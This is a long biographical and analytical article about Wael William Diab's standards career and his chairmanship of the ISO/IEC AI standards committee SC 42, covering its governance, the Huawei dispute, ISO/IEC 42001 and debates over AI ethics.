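# Wael William Diab and the ISO/IEC committee on artificial intelligence standards

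## Diab's standards work before AI, from Ethernet to the industrial internet

Wael William Diab is an engineer and technology strategist who has chaired ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the international committee for artificial intelligence standards, since its founding. SC 42 writes AI standards for any country and industry, covering topics such as vocabulary, risk and how organisations manage the AI they build or use. Before working on AI, Diab spent more than a decade on Ethernet, the wired networking technology used in most offices and data centres, and then turned to the industrial internet, which links factory machines, power grids and vehicles to data networks.

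### How ISO and IEC make standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, are federations of national bodies, one per country. The American member is ANSI, the American National Standards Institute. Information technology concerns both federations, so they have a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. The subcommittee for AI is SC 42.

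A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member), which has one vote regardless of the country's size and a duty to contribute, or as an observing member (O-member), which follows the work. Companies have no vote. An engineer from Cisco or Huawei takes part as an expert nominated by a national body, and must persuade that body before the company's view counts in a ballot. Outside organisations and other committees can become liaisons, with agreed access to documents and meetings but no vote. One national body serves as the secretariat and handles the administration; for SC 42, this is ANSI. The chair runs the meetings and judges when the members have reached consensus, which in ISO's usage means that no important interest sustains its opposition on a point of substance, even if the members are not unanimous.

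Under JTC 1's fast-track procedure, a P-member can propose an existing standard from any source. The rules printed with one such draft (ISO/IEC, 2003) required approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting and 75 per cent of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. A draft with 14 countries in favour and 6 against would fail because it had only 70 per cent of the votes.

The resulting standards are voluntary, but a government can make one close to compulsory by citing it in its rules. ISO and IEC also asked voters to judge each draft as a text that national regulations might one day refer to.

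The draft in question was an Ethernet standard, and Diab had already voted on it elsewhere.

### Cisco, Broadcom and the Ethernet working group

That earlier vote took place in the IEEE, the engineers' professional association that publishes the Ethernet standards. Individuals vote there rather than countries. Under the rules in the minutes of IEEE 802.3 (2008), engineers earned a vote in the Ethernet working group, IEEE 802.3, through 75 per cent attendance at two of the last four plenary meetings and participation in two of the last three ballots. They took part as individuals but had to declare their employer.

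Diab has two degrees in electrical engineering and one in economics from Stanford, and an MBA from Wharton. He came to the group from Cisco, the network equipment maker. His first large job was Ethernet in the First Mile, a project to carry Ethernet over the line between a network operator and its customers. According to his author biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks, his colleagues elected him chief optics editor in 2001 and later chief editor of the whole standard, IEEE 802.3ah, a role in which he oversaw the teams for optical fibre, copper telephone wire and link management. He later wrote a book about it with Howard Frazier, who had chaired the project.

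According to the same biography, Diab was a key contributor to Power over Ethernet. The published standard lists him among well over a hundred voters, and other people were chair and editor. The biography could still be right, because a list of voters does not record who proposed what, and Diab also worked on the Cisco team behind some of the first Power over Ethernet products. But his role in Power over Ethernet is harder to establish than his role in the First Mile.

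By November 2005 Diab was secretary of the entire working group. *IEEE 802.3 Working Group Opening Plenary* (Grow, 2005) lists him with a Cisco email address, and *IEEE 802.3 Opening Plenary* (Grow, 2006), presented on 6 March 2006, lists him with one at Broadcom, a chipmaker. So he changed employers that winter and kept the post. On 20 March 2008 the group elected him vice-chair by 98 votes to 0. He was the only candidate, and he handed over the minute-taking and left the room during the vote. He was again the only candidate at a later election, which he won by 75 to 0, as reported by email to the parent committee, IEEE 802. The minutes for July 2013 still list him as vice-chair (IEEE 802.3, 2013), but in the November minutes the chair thanks him as the former vice-chair (IEEE 802.3, 2013).

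The unopposed elections suggest that competing companies were content to have him in the post, but they are weak evidence of how much support he would have had in a contest.

The work also brought him into contact with ISO and IEC. At the March 2008 meeting, the liaison from their cabling group thanked Diab and the new chair, David Law, for attending its February meeting in person. Within the IEEE, he moved up to posts that covered more than Ethernet. By October 2011, he sat on the IEEE Standards Association's Standards Board, Corporate Advisory Group and Standards Education Committee, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Senior Member Named Winner of 2011 TechAmerica Innovator Award* (2011). By April 2013, he was vice-chair of the advisory group. In *Overview of IEEE Standards Education and Emerging Ethernet Standards*, presented that month at a workshop in Kyoto, Diab (2013) said that working engineers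 use standards almost every day but most engineering students hardly encounter them.

Published counts of Diab's patents are hard to reconcile. In October 2011, IEEE SA counted 65 issued US patents and more than 250 pending applications. ITU's 2013 biography, *Wael William Diab*, gives more than 137 issued US patents. A later, undated biography from the Industrial Internet Consortium, written when he was a vice president at Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, credits him with "over 885 patents" but doesn't specify a country or describe them as issued. That figure may include applications and foreign counterparts of the same inventions, so it may not be comparable with the two earlier counts of issued US patents.

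### What a standard settles: the case of Power over Ethernet

Power over Ethernet sends electricity down the network cable along with the data, so a desk telephone or wireless access point needs no power socket of its own. Yseboodt and Abramson (2019), two editors of a later version of the standard, point out in *Overview of 802.3bt* that putting a voltage on a cable is easy. The standard solves the much harder problem of doing it safely when different companies make the switch and the telephone.

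The first version, IEEE 802.3af, took three and a half years, from approval of the project in January 2000 to approval of the standard in June 2003 (IEEE SA, 2003). The working group, and then a wider pool of voters, commented on a series of drafts and voted on them in ballots that required 75 per cent approval (IEEE 802.3, 2003).

Its best-known figure is 15.4 watts, the most power a switch supplies at its socket. The device at the other end of the cable may draw at most 12.95 watts, which allows for 2.45 watts lost as heat in the cable. A company can therefore design a 12-watt telephone and know that it will run from any switch offering full power, over the longest cable the standard allows, without consulting the switch's manufacturer.

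Before any of that power flows, the switch has to find out what is on the end of the cable, because the voltage could damage a device not built for it. A compatible device contains a resistance of about 25,000 ohms. The switch applies two small voltages, measures the current each time, and divides the difference in voltage by the difference in current:

R = (V₁ − V₂) / (I₁ − I₂)

Two readings are necessary because parts of the device's input circuit use up some voltage before it reaches the resistor. If they use up 1 volt, the current is 0.12 milliamps at 4 volts and 0.28 milliamps at 8 volts. A single reading at 8 volts would give a resistance of about 28,600 ohms, which is too high. Dividing the 4-volt difference between the readings by the 0.16-milliamp difference in current gives the correct value of 25,000 ohms.

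The switch must accept a wider range of resistances than the device may present, so two products with ordinary manufacturing errors will still work together. In the later version that Yseboodt and Abramson describe, which keeps the same method, a device must measure between 23,700 and 26,300 ohms, while a switch must accept anything from 19,000 to 26,500. The switch must refuse anything below 15,000 or above 33,000, and its maker can decide whether it accepts values between these ranges.

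Next the switch can sort the device into a power class by applying a higher voltage and measuring how much current the device draws. This step, which was optional in the first version, lets the switch avoid reserving more power than a device needs. A switch with 100 watts to share can reserve 15.4 watts each for six devices of the highest class, or 4 watts each for twenty-five of the lowest. Once the power is on, the switch monitors the current and cuts the supply if someone unplugs the device or if it draws too much.

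All these figures apply at the point where the plugs connect. Manufacturers decide how the equipment on either side works internally, which leaves room for competition and also left room for the standard to grow. Later versions raised the limit at the device to 25.5 watts in 2009 and then to 71.3, and old and new equipment still work together. A newer device connected to a first-generation switch detects that the switch is older and draws no more than 13 watts.

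The IEEE does not check whether products comply with its standards. It states that their use is "wholly voluntary" and that it does not test or verify their contents. Other organisations took on that work. Electronic Design's *IEEE Ratifies PoE Standard; Interoperability Tests to Begin* (July 2003) announced a week of group testing at the University of New Hampshire's laboratory, where firms such as 3Com, Nortel and Texas Instruments would connect their equipment to one another's. Staff would verify that switches performed detection and that devices showed the right resistance, and companies could fix faults before selling the products. The Ethernet Alliance, an industry group, later added a certification programme.

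A laboratory can settle a dispute about a resistance of 25,000 ohms with a meter, but few of the qualities SC 42 would have to write standards for, such as transparency, are nearly as easy to measure.

### Building on top of a standard

Diab's clearest account of what standards are for comes from his Broadcom years and concerns Energy Efficient Ethernet, IEEE 802.3az, which the IEEE approved in 2010. The aim, according to Enterprise Storage Forum's *Energy Efficient Ethernet Standard Ratified by IEEE*, was to cut Ethernet's power use by at least half. Most links are idle most of the time. Diab (2011) showed a half-hour trace of a file server whose link was in use for no more than 1 per cent of its capacity, and wrote the energy a link consumes as a sum of two parts:

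E = (P_active × T_active) + (P_idle × T_idle)

The standard lowers idle power by letting the chip at each end of the cable shut down between bursts of data. It requires the chip to wake within 30 microseconds on the slowest twisted-pair links it covers and within about 8 on the fastest. If a link is active 1 per cent of the time and idles at a tenth of its active power (a round number for illustration), its total energy use falls to about 11 per cent of what it was, not counting the energy used to go to sleep and wake up.

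The standard does not specify when a system should put its links to sleep. Diab argued that home networks and data centres need different rules for this, and that a common base at the physical layer lets users "innovate on top of the standard". Broadcom sold products that did this, and the slides advertise them, so his argument, though reasonable, was also a sales pitch. Diab also noted that Energy Star, the American efficiency label, was considering the new standard in several of its projects, an early example in his work of a voluntary standard making its way into public policy.

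In Kyoto in 2013 he applied the same reasoning to Ethernet as a whole, arguing that networks for homes, cars and factories could build on the working group's existing work instead of starting from scratch. SC 42's horizontal standards follow much the same logic. They are meant for every sector, and sector committees can add their own.

### Huawei and the Industrial Internet Consortium

By July 2017 Diab was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, a post that later figured in the dispute over his chairmanship of SC 42. He also held several posts in the Industrial Internet Consortium, an association of more than 250 companies, universities and public bodies founded in March 2014. *Industrial Internet Consortium Overview & Testbed Update* (Diab, 2017) lists him as chair of the Liaison Working Group, the Technology Working Group and the Industrial Analytics Task Group,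 and as an alternate member of the steering committee. By February 2018, according to *Building the IIoT Ecosystem and IIAF* (Diab, 2018), he shared the liaison group's chairmanship with two colleagues and had become chair of an Industrial AI Task Group and a member of the steering committee.

The problem Diab worked on had changed since his Ethernet years. In a survey he presented in 2017, 70 per cent of professionals in the field named interoperability as the biggest challenge and only 3 per cent named connectivity. Machines could connect to each other but could not yet use each other's data.

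The consortium drew up a reference architecture, a general plan for how such systems fit together, and compared existing standards with it. It then worked out what industry still needed and passed those requirements to standards bodies instead of writing standards itself. It also ran testbeds, which were trial installations in near-real conditions. One linked Huawei's platform for connected devices to InterDigital's, in a test similar in spirit to those in New Hampshire.

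Much of this depended on outside partners, and finding them was the job of Diab's liaison group. It weighed what the consortium would gain from a proposed partner, looked for the internal groups that would benefit, drafted an agreement and sent it to the steering committee. In July 2017 Diab counted more than 24 agreements, with 36 in preparation; seven months later the figure was above 35, with 30 on the way. The partners came from Germany, Japan and China as well as the United States, and they included JTC 1's own groups for big data and the Internet of Things. Diab therefore knew JTC 1 from the position of a liaison before he led one of its subcommittees. A count of agreements tells us little about what came of them, though joint workshops in Beijing and Tokyo in June 2017 each drew around 200 people. Embedded Computing Design's *Five Minutes with…Wael Diab, Chair, IIC* (2017), introducing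 an interview that October, described the group's task as keeping relations smooth with other consortia, governments and vendors. (The headline has the post wrong: Diab chaired the liaison group and not the consortium.)

The 2017 and 2018 slides already use the vocabulary of Diab's later work on AI. Both sets have pages titled "Building Coalitions to Address the IoT Ecosystem", which show the ecosystem as a ring of parties that includes government, academia, industries and standards bodies. The 2018 talk also presented the consortium's guide to industrial analytics, published the previous October, which covers "the entire industrial analytics ecosystem" and has a part on AI. The guide begins with what a business wants from a system and who has a stake in it, then covers how people will use it, then its functions, and only then the choice of technology. Diab later argued for AI standards along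 similar lines, in what he called an ecosystem approach.

It is unclear how much of this was Diab's own. The Industrial Internet Consortium commonly used the word "ecosystem" and had already promised a "trustworthy" industrial internet in its mission statement. When it announced in March 2018 that Diab had been elected secretary of its steering committee, he praised its "unique ecosystem", and the new chair, Dirk Slama of Bosch, also used the word in the release. Diab most likely picked up the term there, or at least found it in general use. His idea of a shared base for others to build on came from his earlier work on Ethernet.

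## The founding of SC 42 and the choice of its chair, 2017 to 2019

In October 2017, while Diab was a senior director at Huawei, JTC 1 created SC 42 and appointed him as its chair through Resolution 12 of its 32nd plenary meeting, in Vladivostok, Russia. Neither step was final until the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and IEC ratified the new subcommittee. The boards considered the proposal in November, and ISO's board had comments. SC 42 responded to the comments at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18 to 20 April 2018, and the boards completed the ratification in May, according to the subcommittee's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025).

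JTC 1 set up SC 42 as a "system integration entity". SC 42 would write its own AI standards and advise other ISO and IEC committees, such as those for vehicles or health software, on AI in their fields.

### The Beijing resolutions and the first groups

JTC 1 had run a working group on big data since 2015 and had decided in Vladivostok to move the group's projects to SC 42. The first Beijing resolution endorsed the move, JTC 1's secretary carried it out on 7 May 2018, and the working group closed. SC 42 therefore had some well-advanced drafts, including a big data vocabulary, before it had written much about AI.

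The second resolution dealt with societal concerns, a term that can cover anything from biased algorithms to lost jobs. ISO's board had apparently excluded them from the committee's programme, and SC 42 asked for the exclusion to be removed. IEC indicated that its own approval had included them from the start. The resolution acknowledged that the term was very broad and extended partly beyond information technology, JTC 1's field. ISO's board approved the change.

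At the Beijing meeting, the committee also created one working group, for foundational standards such as vocabulary, and three study groups, for computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases. A working group drafts standards, while a study group surveys a subject and reports on what the committee might take on. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee set up working groups for big data, trustworthiness, and use cases at its second meeting, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018. It added one for computational approaches in April 2019.

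At the Sunnyvale meeting, the committee assigned societal concerns to the working groups on trustworthiness and use cases, and it never created a separate group for them. In April 2019 it approved a technical report on ethical and societal concerns, with a Swedish editor.

SC 42 had 19 full members around the time of the Beijing meeting. By January 2019 it had 22, along with 11 observers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the slides Diab presented at a workshop in Geneva.

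### The disputed choice of chair

In June 2018, Ding, Triolo and Sacks reported in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that ANSI had won the secretariat after a heated contest. They called it a consolation "of sorts" to China that Beijing was chosen to host the first meeting and that Diab, whom they identified as a senior director at Huawei, was chosen as chair.

For the contest over the secretariat, the authors cited unnamed people familiar with the process. They cited no separate source for the sentence about the consolation, so it may be their own interpretation. The committee's published history doesn't mention a bargain, but it probably wouldn't even if there had been one.

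Official records list Diab under the United States. The business plan has "(US)" after his name where it describes the Vladivostok appointment, and the committee's 2024 list of officers has "USA (ANSI)". This doesn't contradict Ding and colleagues, because the list shows the national body through which an officer takes part, not the officer's employer. On paper, the United States held both top posts, since the committee manager, Heather Benko, also came from ANSI.

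Huawei did have an interest in the committee's work. It contributed to a white paper on AI standards that China's standards administration issued in January 2018, and it belonged to the large Chinese delegation that presented the paper in Beijing, at the first meeting of the committee Diab had been appointed to lead. Beyond Diab's appointment, Ding and colleagues worried that a committee with a wide remit and a strong Chinese presence could give government-driven technical bodies a large say in ethical norms for AI, at the expense of independent civil society groups. They thought the decision to take on societal concerns added to that risk. But the first report on those concerns was assigned to a Swedish editor, in a working group with an Irish convenor, which gives little sign of Chinese control over that part of the programme.

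Diab's job later moved closer to the committee's subject. The undated Industrial Internet Consortium biography gives his full title at Futurewei as vice president for AI and IoT (Internet of Things) standardisation and strategy. It also lists him as the consortium's secretary, so it can't be earlier than March 2018. For a time, then, the chair of the international AI standards committee also led AI standards strategy for a company in the Huawei group. His roles had overlapped in a similar way when he held office in the Ethernet working group while working at Cisco and Broadcom. Such overlaps make it important to know what powers a chair has, though they don't show that a chair is biased.

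Later biographies leave out Diab's employer. His biography at Quality Digest, which published an article by him in October 2023, mentions long experience with Silicon Valley companies and names only the SC 42 post. Credo AI's 2024 speaker page, *Wael Diab*, lists SC 42 as his affiliation. That is the most recent dated affiliation, and it is unclear whether he still works for Futurewei or, if he left, when.

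There is no known reply from Diab or ANSI to the 2018 account, though one in a trade magazine or meeting report would be easy to miss. ANSI has continued to present him as the committee's chair, for instance in *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), which introduces an interview with him.

### What a chair can decide

The rules for chairs are in the Directives, the two organisations' procedural handbook. The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) came into force on 5 October 2026 and replaced several older texts, including a supplement for JTC 1 (ISO, 2026), so some details may have been different when Diab took office.

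A subcommittee's secretariat nominates the chair, and the parent committee approves the nominee by a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. A first term can last up to six years and each extension up to three, but nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. If the count starts from his ratification in May 2018, Diab would reach that limit in May 2027.

If similar rules applied in 2017, China couldn't have installed Diab on its own. ANSI would have had to put him forward, and two-thirds of the JTC 1 members voting would have had to agree. A bargain would still have been possible, since ANSI could have chosen a candidate partly because China would accept him. But Diab was still chair in November 2024, more than six years after the ratification. Under these limits he would have needed an extension by then, and so another two-thirds vote, long after his link to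 Huawei had become public.

A chair must act "in a purely international capacity" and can't also be a national body's delegate on the same committee. This clause deals with national positions and doesn't mention employers, so it doesn't directly address the concern about Huawei. (Everyone who takes part must also follow the organisations' codes of conduct.)

The chair has no vote, even to break a tie. National bodies, the secretariat, other committees and some liaisons can propose a new standard, but the chair is not on the list. A proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must supply experts. If all 22 members in January 2019 had voted, a proposal would have needed 15 yes votes, and eight members could have blocked it by voting no and giving their reasons.

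The chair has much more discretion once a draft exists. A working group's text goes to the members for comment, usually for eight weeks, and the chair then judges whether they have reached consensus. If they have, the chair can send the text to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. When someone keeps objecting, the committee's leadership decides whether the objection comes from an important part of the interests concerned. An objection that meets this test is still not a veto. If it fails the test, the leadership records it and the work continues.

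A partisan chair could use that discretion to push a weak text forward. All national bodies would still vote on the text, objectors could appeal, and any two P-members who disagreed with the secretariat's plan for a draft could force a discussion at a meeting. Stalling an unwelcome text might be easier, because members keep considering new drafts until the chair finds consensus or the project is dropped. If consensus is in doubt, though, a two-thirds vote can be enough to move a draft forward.

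The secretariat has more control over the daily work. It writes the agenda and the minutes, prepares the committee drafts, arranges how comments are handled, and can propose standards. It must also be neutral, and it shares responsibility for managing the committee with the chair. ANSI won this post, which has the wider powers, in the 2017 contest.

Convenors lead the working groups, where experts write the text. The committee appoints convenors for up to three years at a time, with no limit on the number of terms, so a convenor can stay much longer than a chair. In January 2019 the only subgroup Diab convened was the one for outreach.

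The 2026 rules also encourage secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, which ISO says will widen the pool of candidates and support more balanced representation. This will matter for SC 42 when ANSI looks for Diab's successor.

### Chinese companies in SC 42

The January 2019 slides show who held the other posts. Of the six working and study groups listed, including a joint one on governance, China convened one, the study group on computational approaches, a subject Diab called the "heart of AI". The slides also list editors for nine projects. Three were from the United States, two from the United Kingdom, and one each from Germany, Ireland, France and Japan. None was from China, although a Chinese editor took on a report on computational methods that April.

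The group on computational approaches has had a Chinese convenor since it began. By November 2024, SC 42 had five working groups of its own and five joint ones, and this was still the only one of the ten with a convenor from China on SC 42's side.

Some American analysts have argued that concern about China's role in standards is itself a risk. For *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) read 15 submissions to a government inquiry from American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations. Only one described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned the concern. They also talked to people who work on standards and concluded that attempts at manipulation were probably rare and mostly unsuccessful. A company that wants to force through a bad standard has to win over the other experts and then persuade the industry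 to use a voluntary text. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought Washington could do more damage by banning Chinese participants or withdrawing public funding.

They called their conclusion tentative, partly because companies might keep quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an excessive American response. They also mentioned a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. The argument that industry can ignore a bad standard is weaker where governments write standards into their rules, as the European Union and China sometimes do.

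The problems they considered more serious have little to do with who chairs a committee. The Chinese government pays companies for each proposal they submit, which has led to a large number of poor ones, and it helps others write strong early drafts, which often shape the final text. On that view, the list of editors is a better indication of influence than the name of the chair, and SC 42's list had no Chinese names in its first year.

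Two contributors to DigiChina's *Chinese Involvement in International Technical Standards* (2021) disagreed about how much that involvement matters. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that AI differs from 5G, where everyone needs the same standard and Chinese companies had a clear technical lead. Companies can ignore an AI standards process they don't find useful, so she expected most Chinese state involvement to lower the quality of standards without bringing much geopolitical advantage. Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations was more concerned. He thought only a tiny share of China's standards reflect authoritarian values, but that those few could have a large effect if they became international standards, because people tend to take a standard for granted once it is in use. His point seems more relevant to standards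 on transparency or bias than to the big data vocabulary SC 42 inherited.

More recent evidence shows that Huawei has an organised role in China's work on the committee. *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, describes a symposium in Beijing on 8 April 2026. (SAC/SC42 is a Chinese national committee that happens to have the same number.) More than 30 senior figures and experts from research institutes and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime attended, along with officials from three government bodies. Huawei briefed them on progress in SC 42, and Alibaba briefed them on progress in internet standards.

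The report doesn't mention Diab, and no rule bars a company from briefing its government and competitors on a committee's progress. The meeting was about the difficulties Chinese AI companies face abroad, including that they do not fully align with international standards and adapt poorly to foreign rules. Companies that already controlled the international committee would be less likely to have those problems.

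## The ecosystem approach, trustworthiness and risk, 2019 to 2025

At its first meeting, SC 42, an information technology committee, took responsibility for societal concerns such as biased algorithms. Diab's method for dealing with them is the ecosystem approach, in which the committee starts with what businesses, governments, society and particular industries need from AI, then develops technical standards that all of them can use.

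### From needs to technical standards

Diab set out the steps in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's February 2024 slides, which he prepared for ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. For a detailed account, the slides refer readers to his December 2022 article *Transforming industry and society through beneficial AI* in RF Quarterly, a journal for specialists in health product regulation.

The committee first collects four kinds of requirement: business goals, regulation and policy, emerging expectations in society, and the needs of sectors such as health care or finance. It considers these alongside what the technology can do, who will use a system, and what they will use it for. It then turns them into technical requirements and publishes those as horizontal standards. Sector committees, open-source projects and companies use these standards as a base for their own standards and products.

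According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), the requirements reach the committee through proposals from national bodies, each working group's annual planning, and liaisons and twice-yearly workshops that let outsiders contribute. The committee also keeps a collection of more than 185 use cases, which are descriptions of particular AI applications. A doctor, for example, can describe a use case without knowing how to write a standard. Diab calls use cases the "currency" between committees. The committee has changed the form for submitting them so that contributors can include ethical information.

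Health care is an example of the later steps. A model trained on one population of patients can fail on another, and in 2024 SC 42's joint group with ISO's health informatics committee called this a major concern. The group recommended a report on the problem in health care that would draw on SC 42's general documents about bias. Because the definitions and basic techniques were already written, the health experts could concentrate on what is different about patients.

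Some sectors may not want to build on SC 42's work. RAPS, the professional society behind RF Quarterly, reported a talk by Pat Baird, a regulatory specialist at Philips. Baird thought manufacturers were unlikely to use SC 42's standards for medical devices, though the standards might help them apply existing device standards. This is consistent with the joint health group's later plan, in 2025, for a risk management framework for health care AI software "other than medical devices".

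### What changed, and how much is new

The approach was much less developed in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's January 2019 slides. A single page titled "Ecosystem Approach" argued that organisations were deploying AI from a business angle, with customers, products and regulation in mind, so standards had to cover more than whether systems could work together. Ethics had a separate page, and Diab gave no step for turning an ethical concern into a technical requirement. By November 2022, there was a diagram of the four kinds of requirement, which appears in *The Role of International Standards in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2022), a presentation from CYS, the Cypriot standards body.

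In 2019 Diab wrote that some of AI's effects, such as those on jobs and the economy, "go well beyond IT". The equivalent page in 2024 leaves out the economy and focuses on matters closer to the technology, such as explainability, bias and eavesdropping. Job displacement appears only on a separate list of common concerns. The narrower account is probably more realistic, because a technical committee can do little about employment.

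ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) repeats the 2024 steps almost word for word. Because the chair prepares these plans and the committee approves them, the approach was by then committee policy as well as Diab's view. The amount of work changed more, from 25 published documents and 35 active projects in February 2024 to 40 published documents and 61 active projects by September 2025. Diab had told ANSI in December 2022 that the committee was adding about ten projects a year and had to do more with the same resources. The 2025 plan reports 17 new projects since the previous one. The committee has few reasons to turn work away because its approach treats every sector and every social concern as a source of requirements.

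Most of the method is familiar, although Diab calls the approach novel. In January 2018, before SC 42 had met, JTC 1's big data programme published a report that collected use cases and derived technical considerations from them, according to SC 42's March 2019 slides. The Industrial Internet Consortium's analytics guide also started with business needs. In late 2019, ISO's magazine described SC 42 as the first standards activity to focus on the entire AI ecosystem, but that claim concerns the committee's scope rather than its method.

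Diab is more convincing on timing and the range of people involved. He argues that older IT standards dealt with well-understood environments and focused on performance, and later on cost, security and privacy. With AI, people are working out the uses, the business case and the standards all at once, and regulators and social scientists want a say from the start. An Ethernet committee could assume that its users wanted a faster or cheaper network, but SC 42 has to find out what people want from AI while they are still deciding.

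### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, is the committee's most prominent attempt to turn these broader concerns into requirements for how an organisation works. In his 2024 slides, Diab traces the standard to two of them. The first is that a machine learning system can give different results depending on its training data, so an organisation needs a process for choosing the data. The second is that customers may distrust the supplier, so they want assurance that it has considered matters such as fairness and accountability.

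The committee created an advisory group on the idea in Tokyo in October 2019. In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before a committee starts a management system standard, and in October 2020 it approved the project, according to its record of plenary meetings. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023.

An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover and sets a policy and objectives for them. It assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, chooses controls, assigns responsibilities and keeps records. An auditor examines the records, interviews staff and checks whether the organisation meets the standard's requirements and follows its own procedures.

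The committee agreed in late 2022 to hold a ballot on a standard for certifiers, the bodies that audit organisations' management systems, and ISO and IEC published it as ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It adds AI requirements to the general standard for these bodies. According to DIN (2026), the German standards body, it is meant to help certifiers show that they are competent, consistent and reliable. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can use it as their criteria. For the 19 months between the publication of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006, organisations could seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but certifiers had no finished international standard written for that work.

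A certificate provides little information about any particular model. Suppose a company finds that its recruitment software wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified women and 8 per cent of qualified men. It records the difference, decides that the risk is tolerable for now and schedules a review. An auditor might question that decision, but the standard sets no maximum difference, so the company's management system could still conform. The certificate would not give customers either figure. It could also remain valid after the company replaced the model, provided the company followed its procedures for doing so.

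Diab's 2024 slide is accurate on this point, since it describes the standard as making "the process" auditable. When the standard was released, he said less precisely that it would "increase consumer confidence in AI systems" (quoted in ANSI, 2024). That confidence would be justified only to the extent that well-run organisations produce better systems. They probably do on average, but a buyer choosing between two models would still need test results.

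SC 42 has started work on evaluating AI systems themselves. Its 2024 plan included possible criteria and a methodology for evaluating their trustworthiness. By 2025 SC 42 had set up a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee to work on assessment schemes for AI systems, and had noted in its plan that certifiers could use ISO/IEC 42006 within wider schemes for products.

### Trustworthiness and the case for adoption

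SC 42's work on trustworthiness covers the qualities of the system itself. Diab's 2019 slides list transparency, explainability, controllability, robustness, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, among others. The committee had a separate project on bias. Later projects added human oversight and methods for measuring software quality.

Robustness comes closest to the kind of measurement Diab knew from Ethernet. ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of the committee's series on neural networks, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour. An engineer might prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter the network's answer. Someone still has to decide how large a change the network should withstand, and a limit that suits a photo album may not suit a car.

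Other documents are more general. The specification on controllability, which ISO and IEC published in April 2024, gives a framework for matters such as whether an operator can observe an automated system's state. The one on unwanted bias, from October 2024, offers techniques for reducing it in two common types of machine learning. A standard on managing data quality states that it doesn't define "a detailed process, methods or metrics" and leaves organisations to tailor its reference process. A document that covers every sector has to be general, because a bank and a robot manufacturer couldn't use the same limits. But it gives a buyer less to compare than a specific figure does, such as the 12.95 watts in the Power over Ethernet standard.

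Diab's argument for this work is partly commercial. He says people will adopt AI more widely if developers design trustworthiness into it from the start, and his examples include medical systems that advise professionals and robots that work beside people in factories. The argument is plausible for hospitals and factories, where a buyer may refuse a system that nobody can vouch for, but his slides offer little evidence for it in the wider market. They include forecasts from the research company IDC, one of which is of a $500 billion AI market by 2024, but these cover spending without separating trustworthy systems from others. If the forecasts were roughly right, businesses were already buying a lot of AI before ISO/IEC 42001 existed.

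### Ethical disputes

Diab gave his fullest known statement on ethics in *Forging a positive AI mindset*, an opinion piece that ISO published in September 2023. He argued that public discussion concentrates too much on the risks of AI. He asked whether faster progress in AI might have sped up coronavirus vaccine development, and suggested that it "could be unethical not to develop AI". He compared AI with the early car, which was dangerous and contentious until people built guardrails around it, and he described standards as an interface between what technology can do and what society expects.

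The piece also attributes biased data, poor transparency and privacy problems to "unscrupulous use of the technology, not the technology itself". This is hard to reconcile with SC 42's work on standards for data quality and robustness, which would be much less necessary if bad intentions were the main problem. A conscientious hospital can train a model on records that underrepresent some of its patients, and Diab's slides list "inadvertent algorithmic consequences" among the common concerns about AI.

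Diab's answer to disagreement about ethics is to involve more people, from more countries and professions. How far this can work depends on what people disagree about. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve those 70 people, so the approval rates would be 50 and 20 per cent. To approve 70 people at equal rates, the lender would have to accept 35 from each group, rejecting 15 people in the first who would repay and accepting 15 in the second who wouldn't. Engineers can agree on how to calculate both kinds of fairness, and a shared definition would make it harder for a lender to invent a flattering one. But the choice between them depends on what people think a lender owes its applicants, and on why the groups differ.

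IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere* similarly argues that whether a bias is ethical depends on its purpose, its context and its effect on the people concerned. SC 42 has sometimes handled such differences by writing them into the definition. In *Beneficial AI*, presented at a committee workshop, Kwan (2023) described a beneficial system as one that its stakeholders perceive as beneficial, "in the eyes of the beholders". The stakeholders included the people who make the system, use it or are affected by it. The committee's 2025 report on the subject also describes benefits as stakeholders perceive them. People with opposing views can accept that wording, but it doesn't help them decide whether to deploy a system that benefits its users and harms someone else.

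The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reached a related conclusion about standards for European AI law. It thought more participation by civil society would broaden the range of views but was unlikely to supply the political and legal guidance that standards writers need to interpret the law's broad requirements. Consensus rules add to the difficulty because a committee that must avoid sustained opposition will agree more easily on a list of things to consider than on a limit. SC 42's first document on ethics was an overview, and the specification it started afterwards offers guidance.

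### Two ways of managing risk

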